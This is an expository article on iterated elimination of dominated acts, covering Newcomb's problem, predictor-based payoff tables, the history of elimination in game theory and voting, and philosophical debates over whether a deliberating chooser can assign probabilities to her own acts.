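# Iterated elimination of dominated acts when the chooser knows her own mind

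## Dominated acts, predictors and knowledge of one's own choice

In decision theory, one act dominates another when it gives a better result whatever the world turns out to be like. Iterated elimination of dominated acts removes every dominated act, then any act that has become dominated in the smaller problem, and so on until no dominated acts remain. Game theorists use it for players who reason about one another. A version of it also applies to a single person whose payoffs depend on somebody's earlier forecast of what she would do. When she eliminates an act, she also eliminates the possibility that the forecaster expected it. The justification for this extra step has to come from what she knows about herself.

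### Payoff tables and dominance

A payoff table has a row for each act open to the chooser and a column for each state, which is one way the world may be for all she knows. The states are mutually exclusive and together cover every possibility. Each cell holds a payoff, a number for how good that act is in that state by her own standards. For example, a market trader must choose between a pitch in a covered hall and one in the street, and she cares only about the day's takings in dollars.

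| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Hall | 80 | 120 |
| Street | 50 | 110 |

An act is *strongly dominated* (many game theorists say "strictly") when a single alternative is better in every state. The street pitch is strongly dominated here because the hall brings in more in either weather. The alternative must be the same in every state, because an act that is worse than one alternative in the rain and a different one in dry weather may still be a sensible compromise between them.

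If the street also took 120 on a dry day, the hall would never be worse and would be better in the rain. The street pitch would then be only *weakly dominated*, meaning that it is never better than some alternative and is worse than that alternative in at least one state. A trader certain of dry weather would lose nothing by choosing the street, whereas in the original table she would lose by it whatever she believed about the weather. If the street took 130 on a dry day, neither act would dominate, and the trader would have to consider how likely rain is.

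Dominance reasoning is attractive because it lets the chooser skip that question. But it can go badly wrong, as in the case of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the payoffs.

| | Will pass | Won't pass |
|---|---|---|
| Study | 1 | −8 |
| Don't study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in both columns, since the student has more fun, but studying makes her more likely to pass. If her chance of passing is 90% with study and 20% without, studying is worth 0.1 on average and not studying is worth −0.6.

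So the states must be independent of the acts, but "independent" can mean several things. Logical independence requires only that every combination of act and state is possible. The exam case meets this condition, so the condition is clearly too weak. A state is probabilistically independent of an act if learning that she does the act does not change the probability of the state. It is causally independent if the act has no influence on whether the state obtains. The states in the student's table are neither probabilistically nor causally independent of the acts, so the example doesn't help us choose between these two senses.

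### Newcomb's problem

The two tests give different answers in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The chooser may take the opaque box alone or take both. A very reliable predictor has already forecast her decision, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that she would take that box alone. She knows all this.

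| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The dominance argument for taking both boxes is that the million is either already in the opaque box or not, and in either case both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. The opposing argument starts from the predictor's record. People who take only the opaque box nearly always leave with a million dollars, while people who take both nearly always leave with a thousand.

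*Scientific American* put Newcomb's problem to its readers in 1973. The following year, Gardner printed Nozick's review of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve it in his column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Eighty-nine favoured one box and 37 favoured both; most of the rest thought the set-up impossible or contradictory, and five proposed to cheat. Many letter writers objected that dominance reasoning requires states that are probabilistically independent of the acts, which the contents of the opaque box are not. Nozick had formulated that rule in his original essay and then rejected it because of cases like this one.

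Nozick describes a man who knows that his father is either S or T. S carried a gene that causes a painful disease in one's middle thirties and also a tendency towards scholarship, and he would certainly have passed it on. T did not carry it. The man is deciding between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the disease. He chooses baseball because an academic career would be evidence that S is his father. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the choice cannot affect who the man's father is, even though it may change his estimate. Nozick concluded that dominance reasoning requires states that the act does not *influence*, and that probabilistic dependence alone does not rule it out. He also cautioned that a clear parallel case does not settle a hard one unless the person offering it can explain why the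 hard case seemed less clear, a point that partisans on both sides tend to overlook.

The choice of columns matters for the same reason. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) compares the table above with one whose columns are "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". Taking one box then pays $1,000,000 or $0, taking both pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither act dominates the other. But the chooser influences whether the predictor is correct. If the forecast was "both boxes", she makes it true by taking both and false by taking one. Columns that record the forecast itself avoid this problem because her choice does not influence what the predictor foresaw.

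Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, state the causal requirement precisely. A state is causally act-independent for a chooser if she knows, for each of her acts, that the state obtains if and only if it would obtain were she to do that act. One act causally dominates another if it is better in every member of a set of such states. They also argue that choosing a causally dominated act is sometimes permissible, but the definition does not depend on that. In their example of a table that fails the requirement, a trustworthy extortionist will smash a moviegoer's windshield unless she pays him $10. Whether the windshield ends up broken or whole, she is $10 better off if she hasn't paid, yet she should obviously pay.

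Two theories of rational choice stand behind this quarrel. The evidential one is older than the puzzle: the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had set it out in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and Nozick presented Newcomb's problem as a collision between Jeffrey's rule and dominance. The causal one came afterwards, in response to the puzzle. Write u(A, S) for the payoff of act A in state S, and P for the chooser's probabilities. *Evidential decision theory* tells her to maximise

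V(A) = Σ P(S given A) × u(A, S),

where the sum runs over all the states and each state has the probability it would have on the news that she does A. *Causal decision theory* tells her to maximise

U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S),

where the states are ones she does not influence and their probabilities stay the same from act to act. U(A) is the act's *causal expected utility*.

With a predictor whom she trusts to be right 95% of the time, V is 950,000 for one box and 51,000 for both. If utility is proportional to money, V is higher for one box whenever she trusts the predictor to be right more than 50.05% of the time. U is higher for both boxes by exactly 1,000, however likely she thinks it is that the million is there. In general, if one act beats another in every state, it has the higher average under any single set of weights, so a strongly dominated act can never maximise causal expected utility.

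Stalnaker gave an early statement of the causal rule in a letter of May 1972, later published as *Letter to David Lewis* (Stalnaker 1980). He proposed weighting each outcome by the probability that it would come about if the agent were to act. For a state S that she cannot influence, this probability is P(S). An act may be a sign of a good state without contributing to it, and he wrote that "only an ostrich" would count that as a reason for doing it. There is still no consensus on the rule. The elimination of dominated acts belongs to causal decision theory. An evidential decision theorist will not start it, because she does not accept that dominance in a table of forecasts is a reason to reject any act.

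### Removing an act together with its forecast

A *prediction state* is the state in which the predictor foresaw a given act, and pA is the prediction state for act A. Newcomb's problem has only two acts and two prediction states, which leaves little room for repeated elimination. The example below adds a third act to show the procedure, and its payoffs are invented.

| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
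| A | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 5 |

B beats C in every column, so C is strongly dominated. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because A is better in pA and pB but B is much better in pC. We now strike out both C and pC.

| | pA | pB |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 |

In the smaller table, A beats B in both columns. Removing B and pB leaves one cell, in which the chooser does A, the predictor foresaw A, and the payoff is 4. We can call this operation *paired elimination*. It removes a dominated act together with its own prediction state, then tests the smaller table again. It can use strong dominance, as here, or weak dominance. In Newcomb's problem, it takes one round and leaves the cell in which the chooser takes both boxes and gets $1,000. Defenders of taking both boxes expect no more than that, but still think it is the right choice.

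The second round of elimination depends on removing the column for pC. If the chooser removed only the row for C, A would still not dominate B, because B would pay 6 in pC and A nothing. If she then gave pC a probability of 0.3 and divided the rest equally between pA and pB, B would have a causal expected utility of 3.9 and A only 3.15, so B would be the right choice by the causal rule. If pC has zero probability, A is better however she divides the rest between pA and pB.

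To cross out pC, the chooser needs a justification beyond the payoff table, which lists what each act would bring in each state but does not rule out any state. The fact that C compares badly with B does not imply anything about what a predictor wrote down yesterday. Similarly, it would be absurd for the trader in the market to cross out dry weather because she rejects the street pitch, since her choice and the weather are unrelated. The predictor's forecasts, however, are reliably linked to the chooser's acts.

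Even so, reliability is only half of what she needs. A perfect predictor rules out certain *combinations*, such as doing A when the forecast was C. Such a predictor does not rule out any forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* makes a related point about Newcomb's problem, where some philosophers think that certainty about the predictor leaves a plain choice between a million and a thousand: the dominance argument, according to the entry, still goes through. To get from "the predictor is reliable" to "the predictor did not foresee C", the chooser needs a further premise, namely that she is not going to do C. (If the predictor is reliable but fallible, she can conclude only that pC is improbable, and then the numbers decide whether A really beats B.)

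### What the chooser may know about herself

The premise that she will not do C is a claim about her own conduct, and the answer depends on how she could come to know it. Three things she may know about herself are easy to confuse.

She may know *that she is rational*, in the sense that she does not choose dominated acts. A chooser who is rational but has no opinion on whether she is will avoid C, but she has no ground for dismissing pC. People do often rely on knowledge of their own rationality. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, uses "the happy cases" for those in which someone predicts that she will do what she has strong reason to do. She contrasts them with Professor Procrastinate, who has strong reason to write a review but predicts, from what he knows of himself, that he will not. If someone like him faces the three-act table and expects to do C against his better judgment,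 he should also expect a good predictor to have foreseen it, so he cannot delete the pC column.

She may also know *that she knows she is rational*. She can reach A in the three-act table without this, because once she has dismissed pC the payoffs favour A directly. But she needs it to cross out pB. B was not dominated in the full table, and a rational person who took pC seriously might well choose it. So to be sure that she will not choose B, she must be sure that she has dismissed pC. She dismissed pC because she knew that she was rational, so her premise is now about her own knowledge. If the table had a fourth act whose standing depended on the pB column, she would need that premise to assess it. She can also add further levels of knowledge about her own rationality. Game theorists make a similar but stronger assumption about groups of players, *common knowledge of rationality*, which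 means that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, calls it the "axiom" of game theory.

Finally, she may know *which act she is choosing*, which can give her evidence about the forecast without any premise about rationality. In an example from Stalnaker's letter, someone who has just taken both boxes should be willing to bet that the million is not there. In the three-act table, if the chooser finds herself taking B, she has good evidence for pB, where A would have paid 5 instead of 3. If she finds herself taking C, she has evidence for pC, where B would have paid 6 instead of 5. Only A still looks best given the evidence that choosing it provides. This property is close to what Richard Jeffrey called ratifiability, which Skyrms (1990) describes in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*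 as an equilibrium concept for individual decisions.

A *self-aware chooser* is certain that she is rational, certain of what she is certain of and, when she makes her choice, certain of what it is. The definition doesn't require her to know her choice any earlier, because she may learn which act she is choosing only as she chooses it, too late to guide her deliberation. Some philosophers also deny that a person who is still deliberating can assign probabilities to her own options at all.

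## Removing dominated strategies from games, 1950 to 1979

In a game, the states that matter to one player are the choices of the others. A *strategy* is a plan that covers every situation in which a player might have to move, and each combination of strategies gives every player a payoff. When a player rules out one of her opponent's strategies, she deletes a column from her own table, much as the chooser facing a predictor did when she deleted pC. But the player relies on an opinion about somebody else's rationality, whereas the chooser relied on one about her own. Game theorists removed strategies this way for three decades with little discussion of where that opinion should come from.

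### A game solved by strong elimination

In the invented game below, Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column at the same time. The first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 4, 3 | 3, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 2, 0 | 2, 4 | 5, 2 |

Ann has no dominated strategy at the start, because Down is much better than Up against Right. But Bob does better with Centre than with Right whichever row Ann picks, so we eliminate Right. Up now beats Down in both remaining columns, so we eliminate Down. Bob then gets 3 from Left and 2 from Centre, so he picks Left. The remaining outcome is Up and Left, which gives Ann 4 and Bob 3.

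That cell is a *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only her own. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) proved that every finite game has at least one if the players may randomise, and he used repeated elimination to look for equilibria. He noted that no equilibrium can contain a strongly dominated strategy, and that removing one player's dominated strategies may cause some of another player's strategies to become dominated.

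Strong elimination never destroys an equilibrium, however many rounds it takes. If it did, one of the equilibrium strategies would be the first removed. The other players' equilibrium strategies would still be in the table at that point, and the dominating strategy would do better against them. The player could therefore gain by switching, so the combination would not have been an equilibrium.

Nash tried the method on a simplified three-person poker game. He eliminated the first few of the players' betting probabilities mainly by dominance, and others by assuming that an equilibrium used a certain move and deriving a contradiction. Four unknowns remained, and the equations for them had a single solution. Elimination used this way is a way to search for equilibria. It requires no assumption about what the players think of one another, so it gives Ann no grounds for expecting Bob to avoid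 Right.

### Games played in turns

In 1953 the mathematician David Gale connected elimination with games in which players take turns and see every earlier move, as in chess. *Backward induction* solves such a game by finding the best move at each final decision, treating those moves as settled, and working back to the start. Gale noticed that "the same solution could have been obtained by examining only the normal form", the table of complete strategies (Gurvich 2017, *Generalizing Gale's theorem on backward induction and domination of strategies*).

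Suppose Ann can stop, which gives each player 2, or continue. If she continues, Bob can share, which gives her 3 and him 1, or spoil, which gives them both nothing.

| | Share | Spoil |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Continue | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

By backward induction, Bob would share, so Ann should continue. In the table, Share weakly dominates Spoil, and once Spoil is removed, Continue beats Stop. The dominance is only weak because Bob's plan makes no difference if Ann stops. Such ties are normal in games played in turns. Gurvich describes the general step as a comparison between two strategies that differ only in their move at one position. The strategy with the better move dominates the other, but they tie whenever play does not reach that position. *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games* (Apt and Simon, 2023) extended this connection between backward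 induction and elimination to games in which every play is finite, even if there are infinitely many positions.

Weak elimination can delete a Nash equilibrium. Stop and Spoil form one such equilibrium here, since Ann would get 0 instead of 2 by continuing, and Bob gets 2 whatever he plans if Ann stops. Losing this equilibrium may not matter much, because it rests on a threat that Bob would regret carrying out. Nash gave a simpler case, in which two players get 1 each if both choose their first strategy and nothing otherwise. Both choosing their second strategy is also an equilibrium, which Nash called unstable, and weak elimination removes it.

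However, the deleted equilibrium may be the one that both players prefer:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 10, 10 | 0, 10 |
| Down | 10, 0 | 1, 1 |

Down weakly dominates Up for Ann, and Right weakly dominates Left for Bob. Elimination leaves them with 1 each, although Up and Left form an equilibrium worth 10 each. Neither would lose anything by playing their part in that equilibrium if certain that the other would too. The two kinds of elimination do share a more limited guarantee. Gurvich proves that if a single cell is left, it is a Nash equilibrium, because each player's discarded strategies do no better than her surviving one against what the others have left.

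### Mixtures and the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A mixture of strategies can dominate another strategy even when no single strategy does. Here are Ann's payoffs in another invented game.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 6 | 0 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 |
| Down | 0 | 6 |

Neither Up nor Down alone dominates Middle. But if Ann tosses a fair coin to choose between Up and Down, her average payoff is 3 against either column, so the mixture strongly dominates Middle. Middle is also never her best choice, whatever she believes about Bob. If she gives Left a probability of p, Up is worth 6p and Down is worth 6(1 − p), and at least one of these is 3 or more. If Middle paid 4 in each column, it would be a sensible compromise for someone unsure what Bob would do.

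Nash already allowed mixtures in his definition of dominance. Apt (2007), in *Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, traces their use in repeated elimination to the 1957 textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. Luce and Raiffa were also open about their doubts. They considered a prisoner's dilemma that two players know they will play exactly 100 times. In each round, both players get 5 if both cooperate and lose 3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player loses 4. Defection is best in the last round because the other player cannot retaliate later. That makes it best in the 99th round too, and so on back to the first. Repeated elimination in the table of complete strategies also leads both players to defect in every round.

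Luce and Raiffa wrote that they would not play this way and did not expect most intelligent people to. They would probably have cooperated until some round in the nineties. In explaining why, they came close to stating what the procedure requires. A player loses nothing by dropping her dominated strategies, but she can safely drop the ones that become dominated afterwards only if she is confident that her opponent has dropped his. They did not say how she could become confident of that.

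They also claimed that a strategy removed in this way can never be part of an equilibrium. That is true of strong elimination, but they had defined weak dominance, and one of their own examples is a counterexample. In it, each player plans to defect for 99 rounds and then cooperate in the last round only if the other has cooperated in all 99. The condition is never met, so both defect throughout, and neither can gain by changing strategy. Yet always defecting weakly dominates this plan, because it does better against someone who cooperates for 99 rounds and equally well otherwise.

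### Whether the order of removal matters

A table may contain several dominated strategies. If the order of removal affected the final result, "the strategies that survive elimination" would not be well defined.

In a finite game, the order in which we delete strongly dominated strategies does not affect which strategies remain at the end. Suppose strategy D beats strategy S in every column. If we delete some columns but keep S, D still beats S in the columns that remain. If we delete D, some strategy E must beat D in every remaining column, so E also beats S there. Because the game has finitely many strategies, these replacements must end, so some surviving strategy always beats S and we have to remove S eventually.

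Now compare two sequences of elimination, each carried to the end, and suppose that the second keeps a strategy that the first removes. Let S be the earliest such strategy that the first sequence removes, and let D be a strategy that beat S in every column at that point. The second sequence has also removed everything that the first removed before S, so every column in its final table was still present when the first sequence removed S. D, or a strategy better than D, is still in that final table and beats S in every column. S can therefore still be removed, which contradicts the assumption that the second sequence was carried to the end.

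The argument breaks down for weak dominance:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 3, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 5, 2 |

Middle weakly dominates both Up and Down. If we remove Up first, Right weakly dominates Left for Bob, and removing Left gives Ann 5 whether she plays Middle or Down. If we remove Down first, Left weakly dominates Right, and removing Right gives Ann 3. Up was dominated only because it does worse than Middle against Right, so once we remove Right, Up ties with Middle. The order can also matter in predictor tables when the chooser relies on weak dominance.

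Later work identified conditions under which the order of elimination does not matter. Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1990) gave general conditions on a dominance relation, which strong dominance satisfies in finite games. Marx and Swinkels (1997) found a condition for weak dominance. Whenever a player is indifferent between two of her strategies, given what the others do, the others must also be indifferent between the results. Different orders then lead to the same game, apart from duplicate strategies and their names. The game above violates this condition because Bob is indifferent between Left and Right when Ann plays Middle, but Ann gets 3 from one and 5 from the other.

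Infinite games cause problems even for strong dominance, because there may always be a better strategy. *Nested Removal of Strictly Dominated Strategies in Infinite Games* (Crescenzi 2026) describes a single player who names a number strictly between 0 and 1 and receives that number as her payoff. Every choice is dominated by a larger one. Suppose she first removes everything above ½, and then everything below it. Only ½ is left, and it looks undominated because she has already removed everything better. She could have reached any other number between 0 and 1 in the same way.

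The repair is to let a removed strategy still count as a dominator. Then ½ is removed too, since ¾ dominates it, and the player is left with no strategies. Apt calls this the "global" version, as opposed to the usual "local" one, and shows that it may have to continue beyond an infinite sequence of rounds. Chen, Long and Luo proved that the global version gives the same result in every order, whatever the game. Crescenzi shows that the two versions reach the same result exactly when every end point of the local procedure meets a condition he calls complete boundedness. This requires that any remaining strategy that is dominated by another also has an undominated dominator, which may be a strategy already removed. All finite games meet the condition. Order independence alone does not make the result correct, since Crescenzi also constructs a game in which the local version gives the same result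 in every order but leaves dominated strategies in place.

### Voting

The main early application of elimination was to voting. In *Theory of voting*, Farquharson (1969) used only the order in which each voter ranks the alternatives, not how strongly she prefers one to another, so payoffs could not be averaged over mixed strategies. Strong dominance is of little use in voting, because a single vote often leaves the result unchanged and two strategies then do equally well. Farquharson therefore worked with *admissible* strategies, those that are not weakly dominated. Each voter discards her inadmissible strategies, then those that become inadmissible once the others have done the same, and so on. He called the result sophisticated voting, as opposed to sincere voting, in which people follow their own rankings. He justified the procedure by arguing that a voter who knows the others' rankings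 can work out which strategies they will discard. Under plurality rule, however, the process often stops before it determines a winner.

In 1979 the economist Hervé Moulin asked which voting schemes elimination can always solve. A scheme is *dominance-solvable* if, however the voters rank the candidates, repeated elimination leaves a single result. Moulin removed all the dominated strategies in each round, as Crescenzi notes, so he did not have to choose an order in which to remove them.

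Gurvich gives an example with three candidates and two voters, who have one veto each. If they veto different candidates, the third wins. If they veto the same one, the scheme has to specify which of the other two wins. Only two of the eight possible schemes are dominance-solvable. In one of these, X wins if both veto Z, Y wins if both veto X, and Z wins if both veto Y.

| | Second vetoes X | Second vetoes Y | Second vetoes Z |
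|---|---|---|---|
| First vetoes X | Y | Z | Y |
| First vetoes Y | Z | Z | X |
| First vetoes Z | Y | X | X |

Suppose the first voter ranks the options X, Y, Z and the second ranks them Z, Y, X. For the first voter, vetoing Z weakly dominates vetoing X or vetoing Y. The second voter discards a veto of Z, his favourite, because vetoing X is never worse and sometimes better. In the next round, vetoing X elects Y and vetoing Y elects X, so he vetoes X and Y wins.

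That last step requires the second voter to know the first voter's ranking and also to expect her to act sensibly on it. Because of that expectation, he gives up the chance to get Z elected by vetoing Y, which could have worked if she vetoed X or Y.

In Ann and Bob's first game, the same assumption builds up with each elimination. Bob needs only his own payoffs to reject Right. Ann must know Bob's payoffs and be sure that he is rational before she can reject Down. To reject Centre, Bob must be sure that Ann is rational and that *she* is sure that he is. A longer game may need more layers of this assumption, and common knowledge of rationality would supply them all. By 1979 economists and political scientists were using the procedure routinely, but nobody had worked out exactly what the players must know for it to be sound.

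## Whether a chooser can have beliefs about her own choice, from 1977

A chooser who strikes out pC, the state in which the predictor foresaw C, must believe that she will not do C. In the three-act problem, she needs this belief while she is still choosing between A and B.

| | pA | pB | pC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Some philosophers deny that a rational person can assign probabilities to acts she is still deliberating about. If they are right, paired elimination stops after the first row is removed.

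### Betting on one's own acts

In 1977 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed that a model of a person's decision should never include probabilities for her own acts. Hájek quotes two of his arguments at length in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* before attacking them. One is that these probabilities play no part in her decision. She compares her acts by what she thinks each would lead to and how much she would like it, and she picks the one she likes best, however probable it was that she would. We could never infer the probabilities from her choices or preferences, so Spohn saw no sense in ascribing them to her. The formula for causal expected utility seems to support him, since it contains probabilities for states but none for acts.

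The other argument concerns bets. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.7 should pay up to 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it rains. Suppose a diner can pay 70 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if she orders red wine. She can make sure of winning, so she will accept if a gain of 30 cents is enough to make her prefer red. A bet that costs $9.70 and returns $10 has very different odds but offers the same gain, so it is equally attractive to her. Her willingness to bet therefore depends on the gain, not the odds. Spohn held that the odds a person will accept reveal her probabilities, and he concluded that she has none for her own acts.

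Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends two theses. The weak one is that a person choosing among several options must regard each as a serious possibility, meaning that it is compatible with everything she is certain of. The strong one is that she should not assign a probability to any of them. He argues for the strong thesis from the weak one:

1. Suppose that she can do a or b, and strictly prefers a.
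2. Somebody offers her a bet that pays an amount S if she does a. She now has four options, because she can do either act with or without the bet.
3. At any price below S, doing a with the bet is the best of the four, since she gains the difference by doing what she prefers anyway. Her fair price is therefore S itself, a betting rate of 1.
4. If her betting rate is her probability, she is certain that she will do a.
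5. It follows that b is not a serious possibility for her, and by the weak thesis it is not one of her options.
6. The same reasoning applies to any set of options. Whenever she has probabilities for her acts, her options are only those that a rational person could choose, so the principles of rational choice never exclude anything.

Levi accepts that this result is not contradictory. But he thinks a theory of rational choice should sometimes reject an available option, so he gives up the probabilities. A deliberating person might still attach numbers to her options, but he calls them a "useless epiphenomenon" because she could not use them to calculate expected values.

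To reach step 4, the eliminator wants to infer "I will not do C" from "I am rational", but Levi replies that C then stops being an option. His theses also bar her from assigning probabilities to her own acts, and this threatens the probabilities she assigns to her columns. If she thinks the predictor is infallible, the probability of pC equals the probability of C, so she can't assign one without the other. If the predictor is fallible, she can learn from its record how probable each act is given each forecast, and any probabilities for the forecasts then fix probabilities for her acts. Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem. He also thinks his theses undermine the common knowledge of rationality that Robert Aumann relied on in a 1987 result about games.

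### Which premises the critics reject

In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz rejects step 4, arguing that a person may be ready to do *a* together with the bet without being ready to take the bet by itself. If she has any doubt that she would go on to do *a*, she may refuse to pay nearly *S* for a bet that could gain her almost nothing. Levi answers that this doubt is ruled out, because by hypothesis "*a* with the bet" is an option, and choosing an option brings it about.

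That seems a fair answer about the example, but it does not justify identifying probabilities with betting rates. Hájek is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If somebody offered him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying and his confidence would drop. The bet would change the confidence it was supposed to measure, but that is no reason to think he had no probability before the offer.

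Hájek also attacks the rest of Levi's argument. A rational person need not be certain that she will choose rationally, since her evidence about herself is never that good. Even if she is certain of it, she may need time to work out which act is the rational one, and until then the others remain serious possibilities. A diner who is certain that she will order red wine is still *able* to order white. This last objection is the most damaging. Step 5 works only if an "option" means an act compatible with what she is certain of, but the word ordinarily means an act she could do if she chose. C is still an option in the ordinary sense after the eliminator has dismissed it.

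Hájek gives two cases for the opposite view, that a chooser can have probabilities for her own choices. In the first, someone is weighing two job offers when one university raises its salary by $10,000. It is natural for her to think she has become more likely to accept that offer, though she is still deliberating. In the second, someone has been predicting a stranger's choices from good evidence and then discovers that the stranger is herself. It would be odd if her probabilities for those choices suddenly vanished.

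Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), replies that Hájek overlooks the most plausible version of the thesis, which concerns whether someone deciding what to do can rationally take into account evidence about what she is likely to do. She might have a probability for her own act and still be wrong to rely on it. The eliminator relies on such a probability, so Hájek's cases do not settle whether the eliminator's reasoning is rational.

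The philosopher James Joyce rejected Spohn's premise that probabilities for acts serve no purpose. Liu and Price (2019) quote his 2002 paper extensively in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*. Joyce grants that these probabilities are hard to measure by bets and do not justify any act, but he thinks we need them to explain how a decision causes an act. As an act comes to look better to someone, she becomes more confident that she will decide on it. Her belief tends to make itself true, so it supplies its own evidence, and she may set aside earlier evidence about what she was likely to do. Joyce would leave the probabilities of acts out of the calculation of any act's expected utility, to guard against the fallacy "I am likely to do this, so I should".

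Read strictly, that safeguard would also rule out the eliminator's reasoning, because she gives pC less weight when C is improbable, which lowers the expected utility of B. In slides for a later talk, *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) allows more. He requires a person to use all her evidence about what her acts would cause, including evidence about what she is likely to do.

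Liu and Price accept the betting argument for the model of belief that Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926, in which a degree of belief is a disposition to accept certain gambles. They reject the assumption that the argument holds for agents in general, under any meaning of "belief". Suppose a man carries a digital assistant that works out probabilities for his next act from his purchases and dinner reservations. If we count man and device as one agent, that agent has probabilities for its own acts. Liu and Price conclude that much of the dispute is about words. Ramsey and Joyce agree that what a person does now is up to her, while other people can only try to discover it. Ramsey says she acquires a belief about it when she forms an intention, while Joyce says the intention already includes one.

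### Gaifman's acyclicity principle

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, traces the trouble to circular reasons. In one of his paradoxes, Adam can take one box containing $10 or two boxes containing $20 in all. A perfectly reliable Mr Z. tells him that he will receive another $100 if he chooses irrationally. Taking one box looks irrational, so Adam is tempted to do it for the bonus. But if he expects to gain $100 that way, taking one box is rational, and he forfeits the bonus. The same thing happens when he considers taking two boxes as the irrational choice, so whichever he picks, he will at once wish he had picked the other.

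Gaifman compares this to the sentence "What I am saying now is false". His solution is that Mr Z.'s offer describes no condition that Adam can use in deliberating. The offer is not meaningless to everyone, since Adam might take one box on a whim and be surprised to receive $100. But Adam should leave the offer out of his reasons and take the $20.

The general rule, the *acyclicity principle*, is that a person's reasons for choosing an act may refer to any of the available acts, but not in any essential way to her *choosing* among them. (Gaifman makes an exception for choices meant to show someone else something, such as meeting a friend at the airport as a sign of affection.) An estimate of how likely she is to choose an act refers to her choosing it, so the principle implies the bans proposed by Spohn and Levi. The principle also applies where there is no threat of paradox. If Mr Z. offers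 $100 for choosing *rationally*, Adam takes both boxes and gets the bonus, but the bonus gives him no extra reason to take them. He should not pay a locksmith $11 to open the second box, because that would be irrational and he would lose the bonus.

"I will not do C, because it is dominated" is not circular in this sense. Her reason for rejecting C is that B has a higher payoff in every column. This reason concerns acts and payoffs, not her choosing. She also arrives at the belief in an ordinary way. Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, argue that questions about one's own present state of mind are "transparent". Someone who asks herself whether she believes that it is raining considers the weather. Similarly, someone who asks herself whether she will do C considers whether C is worth doing. Hieronymi likewise observes that a decision gives a person a view of her own future based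 on her reasons for acting rather than on evidence of what is likely.

The difficulty comes when she uses the belief to choose between A and B. She reasons, "I will not choose C, so the predictor did not foresee C, so A is better than B." This reason for choosing A refers to her own choice among the three acts, so the principle excludes it. Yet her reasoning has no loop like Adam's, because she rejected C by comparing it with B, and nothing she concludes about A can change that comparison.

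Under Gaifman's rule for probabilities, a person who thinks that her choice has no bearing on some event must treat the event as probabilistically independent of her choice. If the chooser thinks this of the forecasts, she can use dominance reasoning, but she cannot infer anything about pC from the fact that she will not do C, so she cannot delete the column. If she thinks that her choice does have a bearing on the forecasts, the inference may be good, but she can no longer justify using dominance in a table of forecasts. Gaifman takes the second view of Newcomb's problem. Given overwhelming evidence that people who take one box get rich, he counts the contents of the box as something the choice bears on, even though they are already settled, and he takes one box. On the first view, as Schwarz, who has discussed the question on his philosophy blog, notes, even evidential decision theory recommends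 taking both boxes if acts are evidentially independent of the past.

The eliminator can still comply with the principle, because Gaifman lets people refer freely to their *past* choices. She could decide against C once and for all, and then treat the choice between A and B as a new decision. Her rejection of C would then be a past event, which she may use as evidence about the forecast. She risks nothing by rejecting C early, since C stays dominated whichever columns she deletes. But if she is still considering C when she chooses between A and B, she is back in the original problem.

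### Comparing an act that has probability zero

If she is certain that she will not do C, she faces a further problem. Textbooks define the probability of pC given C as the probability of both divided by the probability of C, so it is undefined when C has probability zero. But C was one of her options, and to say that she was right to reject it, she must be able to compare it with the others.

The causal rule still gives an answer, because it does not use probabilities conditional on acts. With pC at zero, the expected utility of C is between 1 and 2, and that of B is 3. An evidential decision theorist gets no answer until she supplies the missing conditional probabilities, and her answer depends on which ones she supplies. If doing C would show that an infallible predictor had foreseen C, then C is worth 5, which is more than the 4 she can expect from A. If it would show that the predictor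 had wrongly predicted A, then C is worth only 2. Causal decision theorists also need these probabilities if they want to ask whether an act would still look best supposing they had chosen it.

One remedy is to treat conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio of unconditional probabilities. Hájek has long recommended this for other reasons, and Ramsey thought it obvious that someone can have a degree of belief in q given p without a definite degree of belief in p. The chooser could then be certain that she will not do C and equally certain that, if she does, the predictor foresaw it.

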